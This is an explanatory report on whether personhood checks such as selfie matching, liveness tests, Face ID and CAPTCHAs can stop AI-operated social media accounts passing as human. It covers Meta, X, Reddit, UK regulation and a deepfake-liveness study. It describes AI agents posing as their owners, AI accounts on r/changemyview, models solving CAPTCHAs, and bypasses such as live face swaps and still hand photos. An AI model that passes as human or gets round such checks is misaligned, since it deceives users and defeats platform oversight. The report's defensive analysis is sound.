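# Whether proof-of-personhood checks can stop AI-operated accounts from passing as humans on social platforms

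## What a personhood check can establish

A personhood check is any test a social platform uses to decide whether a human runs an account. Older checks use puzzles or codes sent by text message. Newer ones use a short video selfie, a comparison of that selfie with the profile photos, a fingerprint or face unlock on the user's phone, or a digital credential that an outside organization issues once per person. Reddit announced its plan for newer checks in March 2026, Meta launched a selfie badge for Facebook that July, and X added a liveness check in October. On all three companies' platforms, software now runs accounts that other users mistake for people.

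Suppose that Ruth, a real woman, opens an account under her own name with her own photographs. The platform asks for a video selfie, her face matches the photographs, and the account passes. She then connects the account to an AI agent, gives it a few lines on what people should think about her town's new bypass, and writes nothing more herself. The agent picks the threads, writes the replies and answers the private messages. Everyone who talks to Ruth's account is now talking to software, even though the check worked as its designers intended.

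An AI agent can operate a person's account without anyone hacking it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents and platform access, describes such agents as account-level proxies. Once a user authorises one, it can read, compare, fill in forms, draft messages and carry out long chains of tasks inside the account, and its authority comes entirely from the account holder.

### Four separate claims

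Someone who sees "verified" beside Ruth's name could take it to mean any of these:

- Presence: a living human was there when the check took place.
- Match: that human is the person in the account's photos.
- Uniqueness: that human has no other verified account on the platform.
- Control: that human is choosing what the account does now.

A liveness test checks presence. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining liveness detection*, describes it as deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor. If Ruth had filled her profile with pictures of a stranger, she would still have passed this test. The platform would have had to compare her face with the pictures to find that they did not match. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* explains that when people recover lost accounts, the company turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that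 represents it, and compares the selfie's embedding with those of the profile photos. This is a one-to-one match because it involves the photos of only one account.

If Ruth has six accounts, all with photos of her own face, her selfie matches the photos on each one, so every account satisfies match even though uniqueness fails. To catch her, the platform has to run a one-to-many search, which compares her face with every face it has enrolled. In *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, a critique for the British campaign group Clean Up the Internet, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) found no stated limit on how many Facebook accounts one face may verify. Meta may run such a search without announcing it.

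Uniqueness matters because of the Sybil attack, in which one party controls many accounts that appear to be different people. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper about computer networks, gave the attack its name. It showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. A social platform is already a central authority, so its problem is the practical one of certifying something that one person cannot have many of.

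Reputation scores do not solve this problem. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that no symmetric reputation function (roughly, one that scores all accounts by the same rule with no trusted starting point) can withstand Sybil attacks. It also cites Friedman and Resnick's finding that when pseudonyms are easy to create, a community has to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones. Proof of personhood is the more direct remedy because it makes each extra identity harder to obtain. The term can mean evidence that an account belongs to a real human or, more strictly, to a human who holds no other account.

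If Ruth has a single account and her agent runs it, the account still belongs to one unique person, but she isn't the one controlling it. Ari Juels, a Cornell computer scientist, helped design a system that gives each person one private identity based on existing documents. In *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says this "does not ensure that the user's activities are user-driven rather than AI", though he thinks it makes users more accountable. Repeating the check would not help much here, because Ruth would pass it every time.

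The claims also do not always build on one another. A man who types every word himself but uses a cartoon avatar has full control of his account, but no profile photo to compare with a selfie.

Companies tend to conflate presence and match with control. According to Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026), the badge means that a profile belongs to a real person who completed the selfie check, which fairly describes presence and match. In the same announcement, Meta calls the badge a signal that "there's a real person on the other end" before someone answers a listing or accepts a date. Most readers would take that as a claim about control, which a selfie taken months earlier cannot support. At X, head of product Nikita Bier warned in February that the company could suspend accounts operated without a human tapping on the screen, PiunikaWeb reported. That rule concerns control, but the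 test X introduced eight months later checks for presence.

### Which accounts count as AI-operated

An account is AI-operated if an AI system chooses most of its posts, messages or actions, no matter who registered it. This includes Ruth's account, even though Ruth is a real person, and an account that a program opened by itself with a synthetic face.

"Mostly" leaves a grey area, but some cases are clear. Ruth is a human using a tool if she writes her own posts and has a chatbot correct the grammar, but the account is AI-operated if the agent decides whom to answer and what to argue. Reddit draws roughly the same line. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* quotes a TechCrunch report that writing posts with AI does not break the site's policies, though moderators of individual communities may set stricter rules.

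Whether an account is AI-operated depends on who chooses its posts, and the wording of those posts can mislead in both directions. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a large number of AI-run accounts only repost things real people wrote. A detector of AI-written text would find nothing, but the activity would still be deceptive.

Labelled bots do not pass as human. Reddit's policy of 25 March 2026, "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", introduced an [App] label for permitted automation, according to PPC Land (2026). X also requires developers to label automated accounts. The problem is unlabelled accounts. In 2025 it emerged that researchers had used AI to run 13 accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, one of them in the voice of a rape victim. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, responded that the site would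 need to know whether its users are human, though never their names, Social Media Today reported.

A smaller incident, described in Renée DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, is closer to Ruth's case. A member of a group chat had given an agent access to his WhatsApp, and it began to answer on his behalf in a style noticeably unlike his own. When someone asked, it admitted to being a bot, and the moderator removed it and made the chat humans-only. A personhood check on the owner would not have detected the agent, because he was a real person and the account was his. DiResta uses "attribution collapse" for the wider problem that nobody can tell whether an agent is acting as a person, on behalf of a person, or instead of one. She distinguishes this from "Sybil collapse", where one human runs a thousand convincing agents and head counts become meaningless. Proof of uniqueness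 addresses Sybil collapse but does little about attribution collapse.

### From puzzles to faces

Platforms turned to face checks after simpler checks stopped working. The search engine AltaVista introduced the first web puzzle in 1997, asking visitors to type out a line of blurred and twisted letters. A few years later, a Carnegie Mellon lab named such puzzles CAPTCHAs. They were meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Spammers first got around them by paying low-wage workers to solve them, and later programs could solve them too. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) compared measured human performance with published results for bots, which could beat people on speed and accuracy for every type in the comparison. On the click version of Google's reCAPTCHA, people took 3.1 to 4.9 seconds and succeeded 71 to 85% of the time, while a bot took 1.4 seconds and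 always succeeded.

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, solved 100% of that system's image challenges, where earlier work had solved 68 to 71%. They also found evidence that Google relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide whether a user was human. If so, the images already mattered less than this data, and a person who clears cookies for privacy looks more like a bot.

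Some puzzles can still help tell people from AI agents. *COGNITION* (2025) found that AI models solved recognition puzzles reliably and cheaply but could hardly do a few others, such as counting dice. People passed the new designs in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) 98.8% of the time, while AI agents mostly failed. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages, and four of the eight solved every distorted-text puzzle. When the test also required a plausible trail of clicks and drags, the top score was 45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to about 24% on the same kinds of puzzle. Developers have since released stronger models, so these margins have probably shrunk. Even a puzzle that no AI could solve would not stop someone from hiring a person to solve it for a thousand accounts.

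Adler and colleagues point out that phone numbers and email addresses are not scarce enough to show that two users are different people, and virtual numbers have made phone numbers even weaker evidence. A person can have many email addresses but has only one face. Personhood credentials are similarly scarce because each issuer gives a person at most one, ideally after a step offline, where an AI system cannot pass as a human.

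### Two error rates

Vendors and testing laboratories describe a liveness test by two numbers. The definitions in Idiap's *Information About Evaluations*, a document from an accredited biometrics laboratory, come down to this:

- Attack acceptance rate (APCER in the ISO standard) = fake attempts that the test accepts ÷ all fake attempts.
- False rejection rate (BPCER) = genuine attempts that the test rejects ÷ all genuine attempts.

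For a given test, a stricter threshold lowers the attack acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate, so either figure means little without the other. Both rates also describe single attempts, so if the attack acceptance rate is 5%, an attacker who gets three independent tries has about a 14% chance of passing at least once.

The share of fakes among the accounts that pass depends on the mix of attackers and genuine users who try, as well as on the test's attack acceptance and false rejection rates. Suppose a test accepts 5% of attackers and rejects 2% of genuine users. If a million genuine users and 10,000 attackers each try once, the test turns away 20,000 real people and lets in 500 fakes, about one in every 2,000 accounts that pass. If attackers make half of all attempts, nearly 5% of the accounts that pass are fake.

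The numbers cover less than they seem to. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017), the standard for testing and reporting, deals only with attacks at the sensor, such as a photo or a mask held up to a real camera. It does not cover fake video that an attacker feeds into the app in place of the camera's picture. Ruth's case is also outside its scope, in a sense, because her selfie was a genuine attempt. The test rightly accepted it, and even a test with both rates at zero would pass her account.

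### Badge, challenge or gate

A platform with a working check still has to decide who must take it, and what happens to everyone else.

Facebook offers its check as an optional badge, free to eligible adults in good standing. People without the badge can carry on as before, so it removes no unverified accounts, AI-operated or otherwise. As the title of EMARKETER's *Facebook’s verified badge passes the trust burden to users* indicates, other people must notice the badge, or its absence, and draw their own conclusions. As long as most honest users have no badge, people can infer very little from its absence. British law may make such badges matter more. As Babbs and Stewardson explain, the Online Safety Act 2023 obliges the largest platforms to offer identity verification and to let adults filter out non-verified users. Such a filter hides unverified accounts only from those who switch it on.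 Ruth's account would get through the filter because it has a badge, and the badge might well make her agent more persuasive.

X and Reddit check accounts that look suspicious. When X's systems detect bot-like activity, the user must submit a video selfie or use Face ID or Touch ID, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*. Reddit looks at signals such as how quickly an account writes. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Huffman expects such prompts to be rare, that they rely for now on methods such as Face ID and passkeys (sign-in keys stored on the user's device), and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people the inconvenience, but it makes the check depend on detection, so an agent that posts at a human pace may never face one. If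 X did challenge Ruth's account, she would pass with Touch ID and the agent would continue to operate the account.

The remaining option is a gate that everyone must pass before posting, which is rare among general social platforms. Truliv, a small app, advertises a liveness check for all its users. On the large platforms, the nearest equivalent is age checking. Tom's Guide's *Age verification on X* notes that Australia ordered ten of them to carry it out under its ban on under-16s. An age check establishes only a user's age, not how many accounts the user holds or who writes the posts. A gate covers the unverified accounts that a badge leaves alone and the quiet ones that a challenge misses, but it also exposes every user to false rejection. At a 1% false rejection rate, a platform with a billion users would turn away ten million real people on the first try. Many others might refuse to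 take part. In a survey that DiResta ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, only about 25% of respondents said they would use a personhood credential for social media, against more than 75% for financial or medical services.

A personhood check at sign-up does not establish who or what will operate the account afterwards. Truliv acknowledges on its site that its check cannot stop a real human from creating an account for a bot, and that an operator could hire people in low-wage countries to pass it. The company argues that this is slower and more expensive than registering bots by script.

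## Matching a video selfie to profile photos

Meta compares a person's face with photos they chose and uploaded before giving them a Facebook Verified badge. Meta announced the badge on 24 July 2026 and is introducing it market by market, starting on 27 July according to Babbs and Stewardson. How much other users can infer from the badge depends on what the comparison can establish.

### From eligibility to badge

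Before recording a video selfie, a user must qualify for the badge. Meta restricts it to adults in good standing under its Community Standards, particularly the rules on fraud, scams and deceptive practices, and excludes accounts that show evidence of "inauthentic behavior". Pages, which businesses and organizations use, and profiles in ProMode, the professional setting for creators, are also ineligible. This leaves brands and creators outside the scheme (PPC Land, *Meta's free Facebook badge blocks Pages, ProMode and under-18 accounts*, 2026). Because no Page can have the badge, its absence doesn't help users tell whether a Page is run by AI.

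An eligible user records a short video selfie, and Meta compares it with the user's existing profile photos. The process usually takes a few minutes. Software can test for a living face more easily with video than with a still picture, but Meta's announcement mentions only the comparison, not such a test. Engadget's *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* describes the process as facial recognition and calls the choice interesting, given the company's recent legal settlements and the objections to facial recognition in its smart glasses.

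If the faces match, the badge appears on the user's profile and beside her name in Marketplace, Dating and Groups. Meta plans to add it to posts in the Feed later. She verifies once and gets the same badge in all these places, but people want to know different things in each. Someone buying a sofa wants to know whether the seller will hand it over, while someone reading an argument about a road bypass may want to know whether a person wrote it.

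Meta says that the badge is neither an endorsement of the user nor a guarantee of trustworthiness, and that verified users remain subject to its rules. This disclaimer covers a real seller who cheats, but it includes no warning that a real person's account may be sending messages that person did not write.

Meta also offers a paid badge that requires different evidence. In 2024, applicants for its Meta Verified subscription had to provide a government-issued ID and, in some regions, a selfie video. Subscribers to the Meta One plans now get an equivalent badge, a blue checkmark, after Meta verifies their identity. An ID adds a name and a photograph that a government has already linked. The free check requires no such document, so a user could pass under a made-up name. Both badges use the word "verified", and a Facebook user who remembers when verification meant showing an ID could easily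 overestimate what the free one proves.

### How software compares two faces

Meta's help page on facial recognition describes the use of face embeddings in account recovery. The company has not published similar detail about how Facebook Verified works, but face matching systems generally follow the same steps. Software finds the face in a picture, rotates and crops it to a standard position, and passes it through a neural network that outputs a list of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding. Engineers train the network on many photographs of many people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The software compares two faces by measuring the distance between their whole lists, and no single number stands for a feature such as nose width or eye colour.

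A common way to measure similarity is to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the software has first scaled every list to length one, the highest possible score is 1, which means the lists are identical. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. Ruth's selfie gives (0.6, 0.8) and her latest profile photo gives (0.8, 0.6), so the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger's photo at (1, 0) scores 0.6 against the same selfie.

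The software then applies a decision rule:

accept if similarity(selfie, photo) ≥ t

Here t is a threshold the platform chooses. With t at 0.9, Ruth's photo passes and the stranger's fails. But suppose Ruth's only profile photo is fifteen years old and scores 0.80, while a photo of her sister scores 0.85. Ruth then fails at 0.9. She passes at 0.75, but she would also pass on an account with her sister's photos. Any threshold low enough to accept Ruth's old photo also accepts her sister's, because her sister's scores higher.

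Each threshold t therefore has two error rates. The false match rate, f, is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above t. The false rejection rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below t. Raising t lowers f but turns away more genuine users. Only a better network or better pictures can reduce both error rates at once.

Good networks get both error rates very low under good conditions. Veridas, a company that sells face matching, cites a November 2023 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software. According to Veridas, 150 systems had a false match rate of one in a million while rejecting fewer than 0.5% of genuine pairs. At that setting, fewer than 5,000 of every million honest users would fail on a first try. These results are three years old and come from NIST's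 visa category. Visa photos show a face from the front in even light, but profile photos are often years old or have sunglasses, party lighting or beauty filters. Facebook's false rejection rate at an equally strict threshold is probably higher, and the company has a strong incentive to loosen the threshold so that ordinary users do not give up.

Most profiles also have more than one photo, so the platform needs a rule for combining the scores. If one match is enough, each extra photo gives a stranger another chance to pass. With 20 photos and f at one in a million, the chance of a false match rises to roughly one in 50,000. More seriously, an account with one photo of its real owner and 19 of somebody else would pass. Requiring every photo to match would fail anyone who has used a photo of a pet or a group. Checking only the current main photo avoids both problems but leaves the others unchecked.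 Meta has not said which rule it uses.

### The account holder supplies both pictures

All of these error rates apply to impostors who have to match a face that somebody else put on file. At an automated passport gate, for example, the reference photo comes from a chip that a government issued and signed, so a traveller using another person's passport would need to look like that person. On Facebook, an impostor can choose the reference photos to suit the selfie. Babbs and Stewardson's central technical criticism is that the check appears to compare two likenesses that both come from the user, with no independent source.

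A match between the video selfie and the profile photos shows only that the same face appears in both. It does not establish whose face it is or whether the account's name belongs to that person. If a fake video gets past the liveness test, the face may not belong to a real person.

Suppose an operator generates photos of an invented man, "Daniel", and a video of him talking. The photos and video produce similar embeddings because they show the same face, so the match succeeds. Even a perfect matcher would accept them, and a more accurate network might give Daniel a higher score than a real user with bad photos. The only part of the selfie check that could stop the account is the liveness test, which would have to recognize the video as a deepfake. Meta's eligibility rules may also exclude a new or badly behaved account, but an operator could build up a clean record by letting software post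 harmlessly for a while.

The second account uses stolen photographs of Leila, a nurse with a public profile. If the operator records his own face, the match score is low and the check rejects him. This is useful because stolen photos are common in romance fraud. He can then try to fake a video of Leila, and whether he passes again depends on the liveness test. Or he can replace her photos with his own and pass as himself, under whatever name he likes. Replacing the photos protects Leila and leaves his real face with Meta, which may deter him, but he still gets a badge if he goes ahead.

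The third account belongs to Ruth, whose selfie, photos and name are all genuine, but an AI agent writes every post. Asking for her passport as well would not change the result, because the system has already verified her identity correctly.

Adding an independent source, such as an ID, would help with Daniel and with the fraudster's false name, but it would require asking users for documents. More accurate matching would help only in the second case, when the operator shows his own face beside someone else's pictures. Neither improvement would help determine who is writing.

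A match between a selfie and profile photos is more useful when two people are going to meet. A woman who arranges a first date through Facebook Dating wants the man at the table to be the man in the pictures, and a selfie match is decent evidence that he will be. The same goes for a buyer collecting a bicycle from a stranger's house. In both cases, the meeting is a further check that no software can pass. In a Group where members never meet, it hardly matters whether the person behind an argument looks like the profile picture. It matters more whether a person or an AI wrote the argument, and the badge doesn't show that.

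Even the match can go out of date. Babbs and Stewardson found no mention of re-verification, either periodic or triggered by a change in a user's characteristics. If Ruth replaced all her photos with pictures of another woman the day after passing, she might keep her badge even though Meta had never compared the new face with hers. Meta could check each new main photo against the original selfie, but only if it kept the selfie or its embedding. This check would not detect a change in who controls the account.

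### Why one face can verify many accounts

Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* already requires each person on Facebook to create a single account under the name they use in everyday life, although the company also offers Additional Profiles. A one-to-one match cannot enforce the one-account limit. Ruth's six accounts would all pass, and a lower false match rate would not stop them, because all six matches are correct.

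Enforcing the rule by face would take a one-to-many search of every face on file. The difficulty is that a tiny error rate per comparison becomes a large number of errors over billions of comparisons. With N enrolled faces and a false match rate of f, a person who has never enrolled before will on average draw

f × N false matches.

If N is 3 billion, about the size of Facebook's user base, and f is one in a million, each honest newcomer would appear to match about 3,000 strangers. These figures are illustrative, as are the expected numbers of false matches per newcomer given below.

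| Faces on file | f = 1 in a million | f = 1 in a billion | f = 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 3 billion | 3,000 | 3 | 0.003 |

An error rate of one in a million is excellent for unlocking a phone or comparing a traveller with her passport, but it is far too high for searching all of Facebook. If one newcomer in a hundred already has another account, checking a hundred newcomers would produce about 300,000 false matches, and no team of reviewers could find the one true duplicate among them.

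At a false match rate of one in a trillion, only about three in every thousand newcomers would match a stranger in a search of three billion faces. But that many faces make about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ different pairs, so by the time everyone had enrolled, the system would have linked roughly 4.5 million pairs of unrelated people. Someone could lose an account or a badge over each link unless the platform had another way to tell the two people apart.

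False matches would also be spread less evenly across users than this arithmetic assumes, because two people of the same sex, age and ancestry are more likely to produce one than two people picked at random. Identical twins may match at any workable threshold, so a platform that allowed one account per face would need an appeals process for them from the first day.

NIST tests one-to-many searching separately from one-to-one matching. The key error rate in a search is how often a person who is not on file still produces a match. If errors were independent, this rate would be 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate for a single comparison and N is the number of faces on file. That is close to f × N when f × N is small, and close to 1 when f × N is large. The results that Veridas cites come from the one-to-one test, so they illustrate how a threshold works but do not show how well today's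 best software would search a database of 3 billion.

A stricter threshold also misses more real duplicates, but a platform could tolerate many misses. Suppose the threshold were so strict that the software recognized the same person only half the time. Ruth's second account would have an even chance of getting through. By the time she had six accounts, the system would have compared fifteen pairs. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of missing every pair would be one half to the fifteenth power, or about one in 33,000. In practice, whatever causes one miss may cause others, but a search that fails to stop someone's second account might still stop them before they open a hundred.

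Platforms can also search fewer faces. If Meta wanted only to limit badges, it could compare each applicant with existing badge holders. With 50 million badge holders and a false match rate f of one in a million, each new applicant would produce about 50 false matches, too many to act on without other evidence. Comparing the applicant only with, say, 10,000 accounts that had some technical link to theirs, such as a shared device, would reduce the expected number to 0.01. This narrower search is practical today, but it misses anyone who avoids creating such links. Some issuers of personhood credentials avoid much of the problem by scanning irises, which vary more between people than faces do.

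A search for duplicate faces would not help against Daniel, because his operator can generate as many faces as needed, and none would already be in the database. A limit of one account per face restrains people who use their own faces, such as Ruth with her six accounts, but it restrains an operator who uses synthetic faces only if the liveness test rejects them. Limiting the number of accounts therefore requires both checks.

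The search also reduces privacy, because a platform has to keep an embedding for everyone who has ever passed, whereas it can delete the selfie and its embedding after a one-to-one match. Babbs and Stewardson complain that Meta has published nothing on how it will handle the data from Facebook Verified. Users therefore do not know whether Meta keeps the embeddings it would need to search for duplicates, or whether they have given up privacy without getting the protection of such a search.

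### Whether the badge would count under British law

Babbs and Stewardson wrote their critique in September 2026 because Meta had launched the badge while Ofcom, the British regulator, was deciding what online verification should involve. The Online Safety Act 2023 sets out the two relevant duties, to offer verification (section 64) and to offer a filter against non-verified users (section 15(9)). Babbs and Stewardson acknowledge that it is unclear whether Meta designed Facebook Verified to meet these duties. They use it to test whether Ofcom's draft guidance would catch a weak scheme.

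The duties apply to "Category 1" services. According to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026), by lawyers at Covington, a platform with a content recommender system qualifies if it has more than 34 million average monthly users in the UK, or seven million if users can also forward or share one another's content. On 10 July, Ofcom named eleven such services, including Facebook. The platforms must offer verification, but users don't have to accept it. Under the Act, the process "may be of any kind" and need not involve documents, so the lack of an ID check does not by itself disqualify Meta's badge.

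According to Ofcom's *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026), the filter must prevent non-verified users from interacting with the content of anyone who switches it on, and make that person less likely to encounter content from non-verified users. Ofcom proposes to let each platform decide which features the filter covers, provided the filter benefits users, especially their safety, without materially interfering with the service's core offering. A platform could argue that a feed without unverified accounts is no longer the service people signed up for, and apply the filter only to replies and messages.

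Ofcom traces the verification duties to concerns that anonymity fuels online abuse. Kanishka Narayan, a government minister, gave a similar reason in a parliamentary answer in March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). He said the filter would help women and girls screen out anonymous abuse. A human abuser may well behave better after showing a platform his face, but a law about anonymity only partly addresses AI-operated accounts. It could hinder Daniel, who has no identity to verify, but it does not address Ruth, who is not anonymous.

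Ofcom proposes four principles for verification schemes. The attributes a platform checks should be relevant to the scheme's purpose. The check should be reliable enough for the platform to be confident that users have the attributes they claim. It should not unduly exclude any adult, and users should understand what verification means. The law firm Wiggin (2026) notes that Ofcom does not specify which attributes a platform should check, or how.

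The reliability of the check depends on what Meta claims to verify. A selfie match could be very reliable for showing that a user looks like the person in the profile photos. For showing that the user is a real person, its reliability depends almost entirely on the liveness test. The match provides no evidence that the user is the person named on the profile, because nothing in Meta's description connects the face to the name. Meta's announcement uses the phrase "a real person behind a profile", which sounds like the second claim, but the word "verified" may suggest the third to many users.

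Babbs and Stewardson consider this looseness the main flaw in the draft guidance. They call Meta's stated purpose vague and say it addresses no specific risk from fake or anonymous accounts. The principles largely measure a scheme against the platform's own purpose, so a vague purpose makes it hard for a scheme to fail. They conclude that Facebook Verified would arguably satisfy many aspects of the guidance. It seems most likely to fall short on reliability, the part of the draft they find most substantive. They find the wording loose elsewhere. For example, the draft says only that schemes should check more than one attribute "in most cases", and it encourages platforms to document how they applied the guidance but does not require them to.

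Some of their objections to the badge itself are stronger than others. The lack of an independent source follows from Meta's own description of the check, and no unpublished safeguard in the matching software would fix it. Their other objections concern what Meta has disclosed. It does not explain how it would stop synthetic identities, states no limit on accounts per face and publishes no performance targets. Meta may have defences that it prefers not to describe to fraudsters, though it could publish error rates without giving much away. Babbs and Stewardson credit the badge with being free and visible, and they note that Meta has told reporters it will prompt eligible users to apply. Uptake matters because a paid badge with a stronger check protects few people if few buy it.

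Section 65 of the Online Safety Act 2023 directs Ofcom to have particular regard to whether verification is likely to be available to vulnerable adults. Demanding stronger evidence, such as ID, would shut out people without documents. A selfie match is easier for them, but it shuts out people who keep their faces off their profiles, perhaps because they are hiding from a violent former partner. A platform could offer both routes and show which one a user took, which would also serve Ofcom's clarity principle better than a one-word label does.

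Babbs and Stewardson want Ofcom to set clear safety objectives and an objective standard for how robust a scheme must be before its users count as verified for the filter. Without such a standard, an account with a matching selfie could be treated the same as one backed by a government ID. Ofcom's consultation closed on 2 October 2026, and the guidance is still a draft. LexBlog reports that final decisions should come by mid-2027. The code of practice covering the filter then has to go through Parliament, and takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it.

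## Liveness tests against deepfake video

X's personhood check of October 2026 requires less than Facebook's badge. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes X's help page, which says the check applies to accounts flagged for "unusual or automated-looking activity". Their users need only record a selfie video or unlock with Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint readers. Hutchinson reports that X will soon also accept a wave of the hand in front of the camera. All three options are meant to show that a person is present, but some are much easier to fake than others.

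### What X learns from each option

Software has to judge from a selfie video whether a living face was in front of the camera. A correct judgement doesn't show that the face matches the profile photos.

With Face ID and Touch ID, by contrast, the phone compares a face or finger with those enrolled on it and gives the app only a yes or a no. A yes means that someone enrolled on that phone approved the request, and a phone can store fingerprints from more than one person. X does not learn who approved it. It also does not learn whether the same person approved requests for 50 other accounts, unless it separately tracks which accounts share a phone.

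The phone unlock is probably the hardest of the three to fool with deepfake video. Face ID measures the depth of a face with infrared light and compares it with the enrolled face in a protected part of the phone, so a fake video fed to X's app never reaches that comparison. The operator of "Daniel", the invented man with synthetic photos, could not pass Face ID as Daniel, but he can keep the account by enrolling his own face and unlocking his own phone.

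An unlock does not even prove that the person was paying attention. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) explains that Apple lets owners turn off the requirement to look at the screen with their eyes open. The setting helps people who cannot meet that requirement, but it also makes an unlock weaker evidence that the owner meant to approve anything.

Of the options, a hand wave reveals the least about the user. There is no photo to compare the hand with, so Hutchinson suggests it could be less intrusive than the others. The main question is whether software can tell a real hand from a fake one.

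A trial version of Google's reCAPTCHA uses a similar test, asking visitors to make a hand gesture in front of a webcam. Google's *Hand gesture verification* explains that the software extracts 21 coordinates of the hand from the video. The company says that it deletes the video afterwards, records no sound and never links the footage to a user's identity. Within days, testers had passed the check without AI by feeding the browser a still stock photo of a hand in place of the webcam video, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (2026).

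This trial was limited, Google may have fixed the flaw since, and X may use better software. But someone who fails X's selfie test could choose the hand wave instead, so an easily fooled hand test would weaken the whole check.

### Watching for traces and asking for movements

Some liveness software uses passive detection, which checks for signs of a fake while the user just faces the camera. These signs include a seam around a swapped face, unnatural skin texture and flicker between frames. Engineers train a neural network on real and synthetic videos to score how likely each frame is to be fake. Passive detection takes little effort from users and gives attackers no hint of which signs it checks.

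A deepfake detector learns the mistakes of the fakes in its training data, so it may miss fakes from a new tool that makes different ones. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes that had circulated on social media. On video, the best detector from a university or government had an AUC (area under the curve) of only 0.737. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Paid tools generally did better, but they also struggled, especially with video. Fakes are easier to detect in a selfie check because it records one face at close range and can require a retake if the light is poor, whereas political clips are often heavily compressed and may show several people.

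Challenge-response tests ask the user to perform randomly chosen actions, such as turning her head, smiling, reading out some digits or covering one eye. If the app makes six requests in a row, each chosen from ten possible actions, there are a million possible sequences, so an attacker's prerecorded video will almost certainly show the wrong one.

A live face swap gets around this because the attacker does not have to predict the sequence. Daniel's operator follows the app's instructions on camera while software replaces his face with Daniel's in every frame. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) formally describes the problem for the identity checks that banks use, which pass a user if a face comparison returns "Verified" and a liveness test returns "Detected". A real-time deepfake can pass the face comparison because it looks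 like the right person, and the liveness test because it can reproduce any movement the test requires.

Challenges can still help by provoking mistakes in the deepfake. Software that generates a convincing face from the front may do worse when the head turns far to one side or a hand passes in front of the mouth. If so, a passive detector has more mistakes to find while the user is moving.

### The Brno experiment

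In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Brno University of Technology. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and twelve attacks, in which software replaced their face with someone else's as they moved. The 72 attacks impersonated 24 people and were split equally between two publicly available face-swap tools.

Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five, six or nine requested actions in random order. The actions included head movements, facial expressions, covering part of the face with a hand, and combinations of these. The team scored the videos with an existing detector that had not been trained on either tool.

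The detector's AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still, and it rose to 0.988 when the team averaged the detector's scores across the active gestures. Pairing each of the 72 attacks with each of the 36 genuine sessions gives 2,592 pairs. The detector scored the genuine session as more likely to be fake than the attack in about 316 of those pairs when the volunteers held still, and in about 31 with the averaged gesture scores.

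AUC measures how well the scores separate fakes from real videos across all thresholds. It does not show how many fakes will get through at the threshold a platform chooses. For that, the team reported the error rates of its complete system, which combined detector scores with a test of whether the user had completed each gesture in time. The system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

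The samples were so small that a few different outcomes would have changed the rates a lot. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.3% to 10% for attack acceptance and about 3% to 26% for false rejection. But each volunteer recorded 18 sessions, so the sessions were not independent and the real uncertainty is greater. The volunteers also came from one broad ethnic group and sat in diffuse daylight at a set distance from the camera.

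The team excluded sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were. Counting those sessions as rejections could only have lowered the attack acceptance rate and raised the false rejection rate. The reported figures may therefore understate both how well the system stopped attacks and how much it inconvenienced genuine users.

The improvement in AUC is more reliable than the error rates. Its 95% interval runs from 0.032 to 0.161, and the AUC for the active gestures stayed between 0.983 and 0.998 when any one volunteer was left out. But the gestures may not account for all of the improvement, because the active score averaged at least five separate stretches of video, which reduces random error, while the still segment lasted two seconds. The study did not include an equally long recording of people holding still, which might also have scored above 0.878.

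The results for separate gesture types suggest that averaging mattered. None of them comes close to 0.988:

| What the user did | AUC, tool A | Change from holding still | AUC, tool B | Change from holding still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | – | 0.910 | – |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | +0.024 | 0.924 | +0.015 |
| Moved the head | 0.927 | +0.080 | 0.943 | +0.033 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | +0.035 | 0.840 | −0.069 |
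| Combined two actions | 0.932 | +0.085 | 0.867 | −0.043 |

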